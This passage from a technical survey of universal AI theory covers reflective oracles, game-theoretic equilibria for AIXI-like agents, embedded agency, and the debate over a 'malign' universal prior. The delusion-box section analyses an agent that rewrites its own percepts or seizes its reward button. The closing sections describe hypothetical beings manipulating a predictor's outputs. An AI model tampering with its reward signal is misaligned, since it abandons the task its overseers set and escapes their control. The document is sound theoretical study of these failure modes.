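The positive results use a reflective oracle, the device that Kim and Lee needed for their model-free agent. A query to the oracle consists of a program and a threshold p, and it asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. In later versions the query also includes a history, which the program receives as input. The program may itself consult the same oracle. For a program that always gives an output, Fallenstein and colleagues require the following answers:

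| Probability that the program outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always 1 |
| Below p | Always 0 |
| Exactly p | 1 or 0, possibly at random |

A program can query the oracle about itself with a threshold of ½ and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer 1, so q would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so q would be 0 and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is q = ½, which makes both the oracle's answer and the program's output fair coin tosses.

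In such cases, the probability that the oracle answers 1 depends on the program's threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, consistency requires 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. Each answer is a fresh random draw, so a program can't determine the oracle's next answer in advance.

Some programs run forever without an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise never finishes. A reflective oracle answers queries as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.9, which divides the missing 0.4 between the two outputs. Another program can find that number to any precision by halving the interval with each query, and ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth. The completed probabilities always add up to one, and any program with the oracle can compute them.

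An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

( value of heads − value of tails + 1 ) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If the answer is 1, it shows heads, and otherwise it shows tails. A single query is enough even if the values are equal, so the agent avoids the ties that make AIXI's exact choice so hard to compute.

Suppose both players of matching pennies choose this way. Let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. For player 1, heads is worth b and tails 1 − b, so the formula gives b. For player 2 it gives 1 − a. Player 1 therefore shows heads for certain if b is above one half, and player 2 does so if a is below one half. These rules are consistent only if a and b are both one half, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from either player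 deciding to randomise.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game with a finite number of players and actions, provided that they know each other's programs. They also prove that for every equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The players are ordinary parts of the environment, so the theory doesn't need to specify separately which parts are players.

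### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues turn a finite set of queries into a game. The queries' programs call the oracle only about queries in the same set, and only a limited number of times. Each query has a player who answers 1 or 0. Answering 0 earns p, while answering 1 earns, on average, the probability that the query's program outputs 1 when the players supply the oracle's answers.

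The player therefore prefers to answer 1 when that probability is above p and 0 when it is below, and may randomise when the two are equal. These are exactly the conditions for a reflective oracle. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, so consistent answers exist. The full construction adds players who copy the others, because a program that calls the oracle several times needs independent answers.

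The original proof for all queries at once was not constructive. Leike and colleagues later gave a procedure that approaches a reflective oracle:

1. Put all possible queries in a list.
2. At stage k, choose a probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, in multiples of 2^(−k).
3. Run each of the k programs for k steps with these answers, and reject the choice if it already breaks one of the oracle's rules.
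4. If the choice survives, refine it at stage k + 1. If no refinement survives, go back and try another choice.

Each stage has finitely many choices, so the procedure can return to it only finitely many times. Every answer therefore eventually settles, so the oracle is limit computable. The search is infeasible in practice, though, because there are already about 1.3 × 10^30 possible choices at stage 10.

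A limit-computable oracle can answer questions about arbitrary programs because its answers can be random, which hides enough information that the oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use the oracle to calculate, rather than query, the probability that the oracle answers 1 about that same program. The program could then do the opposite for certain, leaving the oracle with no consistent answer.

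### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues define the class of everything a program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle, where the oracle fills in any missing probability. The class includes every computable policy and environment. It also contains a universal mixture over its own environments and a Bayes-optimal policy for that mixture, which is in effect AIXI with a different set of hypotheses. An agent in this class can therefore have a prior with a grain of truth even if its opponents are equally powerful agents of the same kind.

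Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. At each step t, one of its policies uses the oracle to take the opposite action to the t-th program in a list of all programs. Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere in that list, so for each of them there is a step at which this policy is certain to act differently.

The class escapes Foster and Young's theorem because its rewards have to be computable. A number drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable, so the two results don't contradict each other. The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because any reward recorded to a finite number of digits is computable. But the agents also need exact ties to randomise, and the oracle provides them by adjusting how it completes the missing probability.

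The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for repeated games. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (August 2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of policies. They do both, and they also correct the earlier claim that all players must know that the others are Bayesian.

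In the new proof, each player knows the game and models every opponent with a mixture that dominates all policies in the class. The mixture's weights may sum to less than one, so the program that generates it queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities. If all players then play best responses, for every ε above zero their play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability one. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, the two players' actions end up close to independent tosses of a fair coin.

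Wyeth and colleagues have the players learn an equilibrium instead of assuming that rational players start at one. Someone who has seen an opponent play mostly rock in similar games has good reason to start with paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In Leike and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the players may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their priors.

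### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with the dogmatic priors described earlier. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1's average reward is 2/3 and player 2's is 1/3. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

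Neither player changes its policy, because each believes that any departure from it would probably end all future reward. The true environment has positive weight in both priors, but the players never test these beliefs. If they knew the game, they couldn't hold such beliefs about its rewards.

Thompson sampling, the exploring policy described earlier, solves this problem. Wyeth and colleagues show that with suitable weights this policy also belongs to the reflective class, so other players' priors can include it. It is asymptotically optimal in mean, and each player's opponents are simply part of that player's environment. The single-agent theorem therefore carries over:

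For every computable game and every ε above zero, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response goes to 1.

The game needn't repeat, and it can involve competition, cooperation or both. The players don't have to know how many others there are, or that there are any. Since the oracle is limit computable, so are the policies.

The equilibrium is weaker than the one reached when all players know each other's policies from the start. Players with that knowledge respond well even after moves that nobody is expected to make, whereas Thompson samplers may respond badly to such moves because they learn only about histories that occur. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

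Another weakness is that asymptotic optimality only compares a policy with what is still attainable. Suppose a game has a button that permanently ends everyone's rewards. If one player presses it while exploring, every policy becomes a best response for every player. The players have then reached an equilibrium in the theorem's sense, although all but one of them did nothing to cause the loss.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

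Kusum's 2026 project report applies reflective oracles to prediction without actions. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has the same mismatch as AIXI, since its predictions are harder to compute than its hypotheses. With a reflective oracle O, the predictor ξ^O belongs to the class it dominates. Any program with access to O can compute the predictor's forecasts and build new hypotheses from them.

A contrarian program can now query the oracle on whether ξ^O gives a probability above one half that the next bit is a one, and output the opposite of the answer. This makes the contrarian one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the usual error bound applies to it. Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the contrarian's next bit is certain and the squared error is more than 1/4. For a contrarian of 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 347, so the expected number of steps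 with a forecast other than one half is at most about 1,390. After the last of these steps, the forecast is always exactly one half and the contrarian's bits come from the oracle's random answers, as in the equilibrium of matching pennies.

Kusum's main theorem concerns incomplete models, which restrict some probabilities and leave others open. One such model might restrict the probability of rain after a wet day to between 60 and 80 percent, and leave the probability after a dry day open. Kusum compares ξ^O with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. A forecast of 90 percent after a wet day becomes 80 percent, while one of 70 percent stays the same.

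This corrected forecaster is in the reflective class, so ξ^O dominates it. It follows that

Σ E[ d² ] ≤ ( K(model) + C ) × (ln 2)/2

where d is the distance between each forecast and the permitted range, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The bound holds for every source that respects the limits, even if no program could generate the data. With probability one, the forecasts therefore approach the permitted range. A similar bound covers events over several steps, such as rain at some point in the coming week.

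When the predictor is watching a game, an incomplete model could describe one habit of an otherwise unpredictable player, such as never showing the same side more than three times in a row. The predictor learns this habit no matter how the player makes the other choices. Kusum's bound is also much better than Bauwens and Kuznetsov's general bound for selected bits with normalised M. Adding twenty bits to a rule's description multiplies their bound by about a trillion but adds only about 7 to Kusum's.

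The same method shows that ξ^O is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose ξ^O forecast a 70 percent chance of rain on infinitely many days, and it rained on only 60 percent of them. A hypothesis that replaced each of these forecasts with 60 percent would gain about 0.033 bits over ξ^O on each of those days. If the correction took 100 bits to describe, the gain would exceed those 100 bits after about 3,100 such days and eventually exceed any fixed bound, which dominance forbids. The formal version gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of a range, because a program can't always determine whether a forecast is exactly on the boundary.

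Near-perfect prediction doesn't always reveal everything about the hypotheses behind it, as Kusum's earlier example showed. But Kusum also constructs a version of ξ^O from which a program can recover every hypothesis in the class. This version stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the special histories from that example (0, 10, 110 and so on), which adds at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the total logarithmic loss. Recovering a hypothesis can require forecasts for histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the original ξ^O also allows every hypothesis to be recovered.

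### One oracle for everyone

In all the results about games, the players consult the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because a reflective oracle supplies computing power and can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. Both outcomes are equilibria, as is each driver choosing a side by coin toss. Some reflective oracles make both drivers choose left, and others make both choose right. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could collide even though each was certain of the other's choice.

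The shared oracle therefore partly settles how the players come to have compatible expectations, a question that game theory is supposed to answer. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when one agent uses the oracle only for its own beliefs, as in Kusum's work, because the source of the data doesn't have to use the oracle.

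Computable approximations don't remove the assumption. Two players who run the same search for an oracle but stop at different stages may get different answers to the same query, and neither can tell whose is closer to the final answer. Real players also have limited time, so their reasoning about each other has to stop at some point. Wyeth and colleagues regard a reflective oracle as one possible model of how that reasoning stops, and leave open how closely other solutions to the grain-of-truth problem would resemble it.

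## How does the theory treat an agent that is part of its world or meets copies of itself?

The theory treats AIXI as separate from its world, interacting with it only by receiving percepts and taking actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change how they think. A robot, by contrast, is what researchers call an embedded agent, because the computer that chooses its actions is part of the world it acts in.

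### What the boundary leaves out

AIXI can still represent many kinds of harm. Its hypotheses include programs that stop producing percepts, programs that give a reward of 0 forever after a fall, and programs that ignore the agent's actions, as if the controls had broken. But no hypothesis describes the computation that picks the actions. The formula assumes this computation will pick the best action at every later step, whatever happens to the machine running it.

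Suppose a machine follows AIXI's formula whenever its hardware works properly. Someone offers it a drink that brings a reward of 1, while refusing brings 0.8. At each of the next ten steps, the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, but the drink disturbs the hardware so that the machine picks at random during those steps. Under the formula, drinking has a value of 1 + 10 = 11 and refusing has a value of 0.8 + 10 = 10.8, so the machine drinks and receives a total of 6 on average.

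It wouldn't learn from the mistake either. Its history now contains about five wrong actions, each followed by the reward of 0 that its hypotheses had predicted for a wrong action. Because AIXI treats its actions as inputs, a run of foolish ones doesn't count against any hypothesis, and the machine would accept the drink if offered it again.

### The delusion box

AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so the agent can raise its reward by interfering with its own senses. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated this with a thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to replace its incoming percepts with any others. Suppose the intended task yields a reward of 0.7 per step, while setting the box takes one step without reward and then yields 1 at every step. Over m steps, the task yields 0.7m and the box yields m − 1, so an agent that knows about the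 box will use it whenever at least four steps remain.

This agent's beliefs are correct. A program can describe the box like any other part of an environment, and AIXI can predict its effects perfectly. The problem is the agent's goal, which is to maximize the reward signal rather than to do the work the signal was meant to measure. The same calculation applies to a robot that could seize the button people use to reward it.

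Ring and Orseau concluded that a reward maximiser with such a box would behave much like an agent whose only task was to keep itself running. But Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone, because it can learn nothing from percepts it wrote itself. A designer could also use the kind of utility function described earlier to penalise histories in which the agent sets the box, but would need to know in advance which actions set it.

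The argument concerns what AIXI would prefer once it knew about a box. Whether it would find one depends on how much it explores, and its prior can make it stop exploring early.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to stop treating its actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole history, a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and plans with the resulting percept predictions. A program now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so each action is evidence about the program that generates the rest of the history.

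Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption in a simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the reward equals the action. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, but they show that some sequence of actions prevents the joint mixture from ever fully learning it. The probability that the joint mixture gives the correct reward then falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

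The proof reuses the earlier result that plain M can fail to learn the neighbour's umbrella rule, with the agent's own actions in place of the weather. The joint mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's usual one. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the usual mixture doesn't dominate the joint one either.

The analysis had to cover the worst possible actions because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the theory guarantees almost nothing about what it will do. But joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never choose the sequence that causes the failure. Nobody has proved that the agent behaves badly in any reasonable environment.

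Normalising the predictions also removes part of the problem, because the joint mixture then learns every deterministic environment it can represent, for any sequence of actions, as long as percepts keep arriving. Whether it learns stochastic environments is still an open question. The common claim that joint AIXI cannot learn is therefore much stronger than what anyone has established.

A hybrid avoids the failure by keeping the joint hypotheses' predictions of percepts but updating their weights only by how well they predict percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture dominates AIXI's usual one, so its total log loss in predicting percepts is at most a fixed number of bits higher, whatever the actions.

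Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. They think its main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program. Orseau and Ring went further and described an agent as only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. This removes the boundary between agent and world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

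### An agent that predicts itself

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues moved part of the agent into its own hypotheses for a different reason. AIXI repeats its entire search over future actions at every step, and they wanted an agent that could reuse what it had already worked out. Their agent, Self-AIXI, models its own behaviour as a mixture of policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. For each available action, it calculates the value of taking that action and then behaving as this model predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest value.

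That action is at least as good, by the agent's estimate, as what the self-model would have done on average. The self-model then learns to predict the better action, so the agent's next estimate is based on a better future policy. Repeated often enough, these small improvements can replace a long search.

They can also stall. Imagine a lever and rounds of two steps. Leaving the lever alone pays 0.3 at each step. The first pull pays nothing, but a second pull straight after it pays 1. AIXI plans both pulls and compares 1 with 0.6. Self-AIXI has to predict whether it will pull again. If it gives that a probability of q, and otherwise expects to leave the lever alone, the first pull is worth

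q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7q

which exceeds 0.6 only if q is above 3/7. At q = 0.5, the agent pulls, finds that the second pull is now clearly best, and becomes more confident in itself. At q = 0.3, it never pulls and never sees how it would have acted after the first pull.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI, measured by the agent's own mixture of environments, goes to zero under two conditions. The first is that the agent has a grain of truth about itself, so its class of policies must contain its own. The second, which they call being sensible off-policy, excludes cases like the lever. It concerns the gap between the best possible value and the self-model's value, and limits how much larger that gap can be after the worst choice of next action than after the agent's own choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gap can be at most about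 11 percent larger.

Reflective oracles satisfy the first condition, because a program that consults the oracle can carry out Self-AIXI's policy, and the class contains all such programs. Catt and colleagues expected the second condition to hold except in some exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproved this by showing that, with a suitable universal machine, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never approaches AIXI's performance, even though its predictions of what happens converge. Looking any fixed number of steps ahead doesn't help. An agent that searches ever further ahead does approach the best value according to its own beliefs, and Kim and Lee's random exploration, described earlier, is another solution.

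Small experiments were more favourable. Catt and colleagues approximated both agents using context-tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search. The self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

An agent with a self-model could also learn to refuse the drink. After one bad experience, it could predict that it will act at random after drinking, and so value the drink at about 6. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent always acts as designed. AIXI's formula, however, has no place for a prediction about the agent's own future actions.

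### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. This matters if the world contains another agent like it. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating, for these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. My choice doesn't affect the other player's, so the probability c that the other player cooperates is the same whichever action I choose. Cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, so defecting is better by 1 + c for any c.

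Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. If p is the probability that the two choices are the same, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p > 5/7

or about 71 percent. At p = 0.9 the values are 2.7 and 1.4. At p = 0.6 they are 1.8 and 2.6, and both theories recommend defecting.

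One argument for evidential reasoning is that two copies that follow it get 3 each, while two copies that follow causal reasoning get 1 each and could have predicted this. A causal theorist can reply that the first pair were lucky in their opponents. Each faced a player who was going to cooperate, so each would have got 5 by defecting.

Other examples support causal reasoning. Suppose a gene makes people fond of sunglasses and also causes an illness, while the sunglasses are harmless. Choosing to wear sunglasses is evidence of having the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to advise against it, although going without them wouldn't change anyone's genes. A common answer is that people who already notice their fondness for sunglasses learn nothing more from the choice. But the same reasoning could stop copies from cooperating, because an agent that already knew which way it leaned would learn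 nothing about its copy by choosing.

Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models estimate the conditional probabilities it requires. The second is a good reason to study agents that reason this way, but it has no bearing on whether they choose rationally.

### Where standard AIXI stands

AIXI's formula has a causal form because it treats the agent's choice as an input rather than as evidence. This does not necessarily mean that AIXI always defects against a copy.

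AIXI can still cooperate, because the other player's move reaches it in a percept that comes after its own action. One of its programs reports AIXI's action back as the other player's move. If this copying program has a weight of 3/7 and AIXI otherwise expects a coin toss, the chance that the moves match is 3/7 + ½ × 4/7 = 5/7, which is the break-even point. With any more weight on copying, AIXI cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues give a similar example and point out that the agent cooperates because it wrongly believes its move causes the other player's.

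In a long series of games, much less weight is enough. Suppose two AIXIs with the same universal machine and the same rule for ties have always defected. Two programs fit this history equally well, one that copies and one that always defects, and further defection won't separate them. Let α be the copying program's share of their combined weight. With m rounds left, defecting throughout brings m. Cooperating once as a test, and continuing only if the other player also cooperated, brings

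α × 3m + (1 − α) × (m − 1)

which is larger when α exceeds 1/(2m + 1). With 100 rounds left, a share of one half of a percent is enough. Both agents run the same calculation on the same history, so they make the test in the same round and it succeeds.

This calculation leaves out every other program, including ones that punish the test, and a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI from running the test. But it shows that AIXI can learn to predict its twin, even though no program can compute AIXI's policy. The copying program doesn't need to compute that policy, because it copies the action AIXI takes.

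### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues want their agent to cooperate for a better reason than a false belief about causes. The agent's hypotheses are universes that generate both its actions and its percepts, so each universe contains the agent and everyone it might meet. The agent updates the weights of these universes after every action and percept. Two players may choose independently within a single universe, but the agent's action is still informative because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

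If the prior treats policies and environments as independent, an agent of this kind behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Any difference has to come from a prior that links the two. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link for a universe with policy π and environment ν by

log [ w(π and ν together) / ( w(π) × w(ν) ) ]

where w is the prior weight. The measure is zero when the two are independent and positive when the pair is more probable than independence would make it.

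A simplicity prior creates such links automatically. Suppose two players each have a policy that takes 10,000 bits to describe. Describing the pair takes about 20,000 bits if the policies are unrelated, but if they are identical it takes only 10,000 bits plus, say, 10 bits for an instruction to reuse the first policy. Shared code or a common training process also shortens the description of two agents, though by less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior links policies with environments, whichever universal machine defines it.

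They add that this reasoning favours a high prior probability of facing a copy, since two copies take only about half as many bits to describe as two different agents. However, this compares the copy with one particular different agent, and there are a great many of those. Given the first player's policy, the copy may have a weight of 2^(−10), about a thousandth, while the weights of all unrelated second players add up to nearly 1. A copy is still far more probable than it would be if the two policies were independent, because it is simple to describe. Its overall probability depends on the length of the instruction "use the same policy again", which depends on the choice of universal machine.

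Over universes drawn from the prior, the linked mixture never has a larger expected loss than a mixture that uses the same weights for policies and environments but treats them as independent. The linked mixture can do worse in a universe where the players are less alike than the prior suggests. Some priors with strong links lead to exactly the same predictions as independent priors.

Including the agent in its own hypotheses doesn't fix every problem caused by separating it from its world. The version that plans all its future actions still doesn't use its self-model when planning, so it would accept the drink. A version that searches over only the present action, as Self-AIXI does, could learn to refuse it.

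### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate how cooperation can arise by having two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with each caring only about the current round. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Neither player knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns that possibility a prior probability α, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same class.

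With these payoffs, a player cooperates once it considers a copy more likely than an independent opponent. Every round in which both make the same move favours the copy. The two begin by defecting, if α is below one half, and cooperate as soon as

α / (1 − α) > the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far

Whether the two agents end up cooperating can depend on their prior. Suppose α is 10 percent, so that the left side is 1/9. Let 5 percent of the prior weight lie on a policy of always defecting, and let the rest halve in each round. After four rounds the right side is 0.109, just below 1/9, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If that policy had 20 percent of the weight instead, the right side would never fall below 1/9 and both would defect forever.

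Meulemans and colleagues call both outcomes subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player does as well as possible according to its own beliefs, counting its own action as evidence about the others, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and never completely rule out any history.

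In a stricter notion, the embedded equilibrium, all players share one account of how their policies depend on each other, and each policy must be a best response under that account. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium under the account that if one player changed policy, the others would keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, but it is an embedded equilibrium under the account that the players' choices match. If all players start with the same mixture, their play in a repeated game comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

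An agent's choice can depend on what it believes about actions it is certain not to take. If two copies are both certain to cooperate, calculating the probability that one defects given that the other does would require dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define this probability as a limit. If the copies either both cooperate, with probability 1 − ε, or both defect, with probability ε, then a copy that defects should expect the other to defect too, however small ε becomes. Cooperation is then the best choice. But if each copy has a small, independent chance of defecting, one that defects should still expect the other to cooperate, and defection is the better choice. The copies can't tell from observation which limit to use, because neither kind of defection occurs.

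The grain of truth requires a class of universes that contains these agents. Meulemans and colleagues build one such class with reflective oracles and another with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers questions only about the predictions of its own universal mixture. It ignores the probability of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle divides that probability arbitrarily between the possible answers. But all agents that use the inductor must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

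With reflective oracles, the agents also approach a form of subjective embedded equilibrium in general environments, where they see different things and have to learn what brings reward. This result is much less informative, because each player may have a dogmatic prior. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the condition alone rules out almost nothing, as with Pareto optimality.

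### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can neither communicate nor affect each other. Each does something that the other values, because it expects the other to reciprocate only if it does so itself. Suppose helping costs 1 and being helped is worth 3. Let a be the probability that the other helps if I help, and b the probability that it helps if I don't. Evidential reasoning recommends helping if

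3a − 1 > 3b, that is, if a − b > 1/3

I have reason to help only if my choice shifts the probability that the other will help by more than a third. Confidence that the other will help isn't enough, since a generous stranger who helps regardless gives me no reason to reciprocate. Causal reasoning assumes that my choice doesn't change this probability, so it never recommends helping.

Work on embedded agents makes part of this idea precise. It gives universal predictors that can consistently predict each other, and a prior under which an agent's choice is evidence about similar agents. Cooperation without communication can then be stable among agents that care only about their own reward.

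The convergence theorems don't extend to acausal trade, however, because they rely on observed moves. In the repeated game, the copies need several rounds of identical choices before either trusts that their choices are linked. Traders who never observe each other have only their priors, which depend on the choice of universal machine, and no later evidence can correct a bad prior. A measure of shared description length doesn't establish how likely their choices are to match either, because two agents may share most of their code and still differ in the one part that decides whether to help.

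An agent that maximises the reward it receives, as AIXI does, has nothing to gain from trading help with another agent if the two live in regions that can never affect each other. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from the other player's choice arrives as a percept, but help given in one of these regions changes no percept in the other. Such trade needs agents that care about things they will never observe, and the utility functions considered so far depend only on the agent's own history.

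Traders with different goals would also have to agree on terms. If one could give a little and the other a lot, many exchanges would leave both better off, and each agent would have to predict which one the other would choose. Copies avoid this problem because they reach the same answer by the same steps. For agents that are only similar, the equilibrium theorems don't determine which exchange they will make, and mutual refusal remains an equilibrium.

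## Could agents inside the hypotheses influence the predictions?

The universal mixture contains every program, and some short programs compute whole universes. If intelligent beings evolved in such a universe, their actions could change what the program prints, and so change the predictions of anyone who uses the mixture. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, argued in a 2016 blog post that such beings could have a reason to do this deliberately. People who accept the argument call the universal prior "malign". The debate since then has been informal, mostly in forum posts and comments. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, which offer estimates, stories and analogies rather than theorems.

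### From short programs to manipulated predictions

Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. The universal prior weights programs by their length, however long they take to run.
2. Some short programs compute universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of these.
3. Each such program also needs a rule for which part of its universe to print. The inhabitants may come to control some of the places that a short rule would pick out.
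4. The inhabitants discover that their laws are simple. They infer that programs containing them have a noticeable weight in a universal prior that someone elsewhere may be using to make important decisions.
5. They work out what data that person has seen and write the same data in the places they control. Programs that print from those places therefore predict correctly and keep their weight.
6. When a decision they care about comes up, they write something else, which changes the prediction.

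Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a simple universe. The game is a grid of cells that live or die at each tick depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A program could run the game and print the state of one cell at regular intervals. Inhabitants who wanted to influence the prior would look for cells that are easy to describe, such as those near the starting pattern, and take control of them. Xu gives the example of someone who uses the predictor to choose which program to write and run next. The inhabitants could try to get that person to run a program that serves their own aims.

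Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. The program contains only a universe's laws, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. The deviation follows from what the universe's inhabitants want, so the program doesn't have to describe it separately.

A program can be much shorter than a description of something it produces. A few lines of code can count through the whole numbers and eventually print any given 100-digit number, although most such numbers take about 330 bits to describe. But picking that number out of the output still takes about 330 bits, and whether Christiano's argument works depends on how many bits this kind of selection requires.

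### Counting the bits

Suppose the data come from a camera. The ordinary hypothesis computes our universe and then reads the camera's record. It needs bits for the laws and starting conditions, and more bits to say where the camera is and how to decode its memory. The rival hypothesis computes a simpler universe and reads a place that its inhabitants control. These figures are invented to show how the comparison works:

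| | Ordinary hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 300 bits | 280 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 200 bits | 150 bits |
| The inhabitants make the attempt | | 20 bits |
| They choose this record as their target | | 30 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 480 bits |

The last two penalties are probabilities expressed in bits. If one suitable civilisation in a million makes the attempt, the rival's weight falls as much as if its program were 20 bits longer. If the inhabitants spread their efforts evenly over a billion targets, the weight falls by the equivalent of another 30 bits.

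A 20-bit advantage gives the rival starting odds of about a million to one in its favour. Both hypotheses predict the record so far with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves these odds unchanged, however long the record is. If the rival then predicts a 0 where the ordinary hypothesis predicts a 1, a mixture of the two gives the 1 a probability of about one in a million.

The rival could have an advantage because its inhabitants do part of the searching. A program that reads our camera has to pick the camera out from every other place in our universe, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants can ignore places where nobody is making a decision and concentrate on people whose universal machine gives the inhabitants' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On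 those numbers, these restrictions would save the rival 30 to 40 bits.

Xu's estimate of the information needed to specify the rival's universe is much less convincing. The shortest program he cites for the Game of Life is 6 bytes long in a language that suits it, and contains perhaps 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the rule that reads the output. He rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes describe a square of 64 cells, and he gives no evidence that any such square leads to intelligent life. He compares his total with the million or so bytes of data that someone would have before making an important decision. This comparison doesn't favour the rival, because the ordinary hypothesis can also produce a lot of data from a short program.

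*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a forum post with a long exchange between its author and Christiano, gives estimates that favour ordinary hypotheses over those in which agents try to influence the predictions. It compares the latter with a program that directly searches possible worlds for records that matter to decision-makers and prints them. This program gets the same benefit from ignoring unimportant places but involves no agents with aims of their own.

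| What the rival needs | The critic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits |
| The program has not yet begun to print | 18 bits |
| The agents guess correctly how the output works | 40 bits |
| They decide to reproduce important records | 15 bits |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 bits |
| Total | 96 bits |
| The direct program | 30 bits |

On these figures, the rival is 66 bits behind. During the exchange, the critic lowers the third estimate to 25 bits, which still leaves a gap of 51. Christiano replies that the rival's program could also search many possible worlds for something a civilisation had built to be found, such as a beacon, which he thinks is easier to specify than an important decision. He also finds it surprising that the last two steps together put the chance of an attempt at only one in a million. The critic accepts that a search would save the rival many bits,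 but the two never agree on a total.

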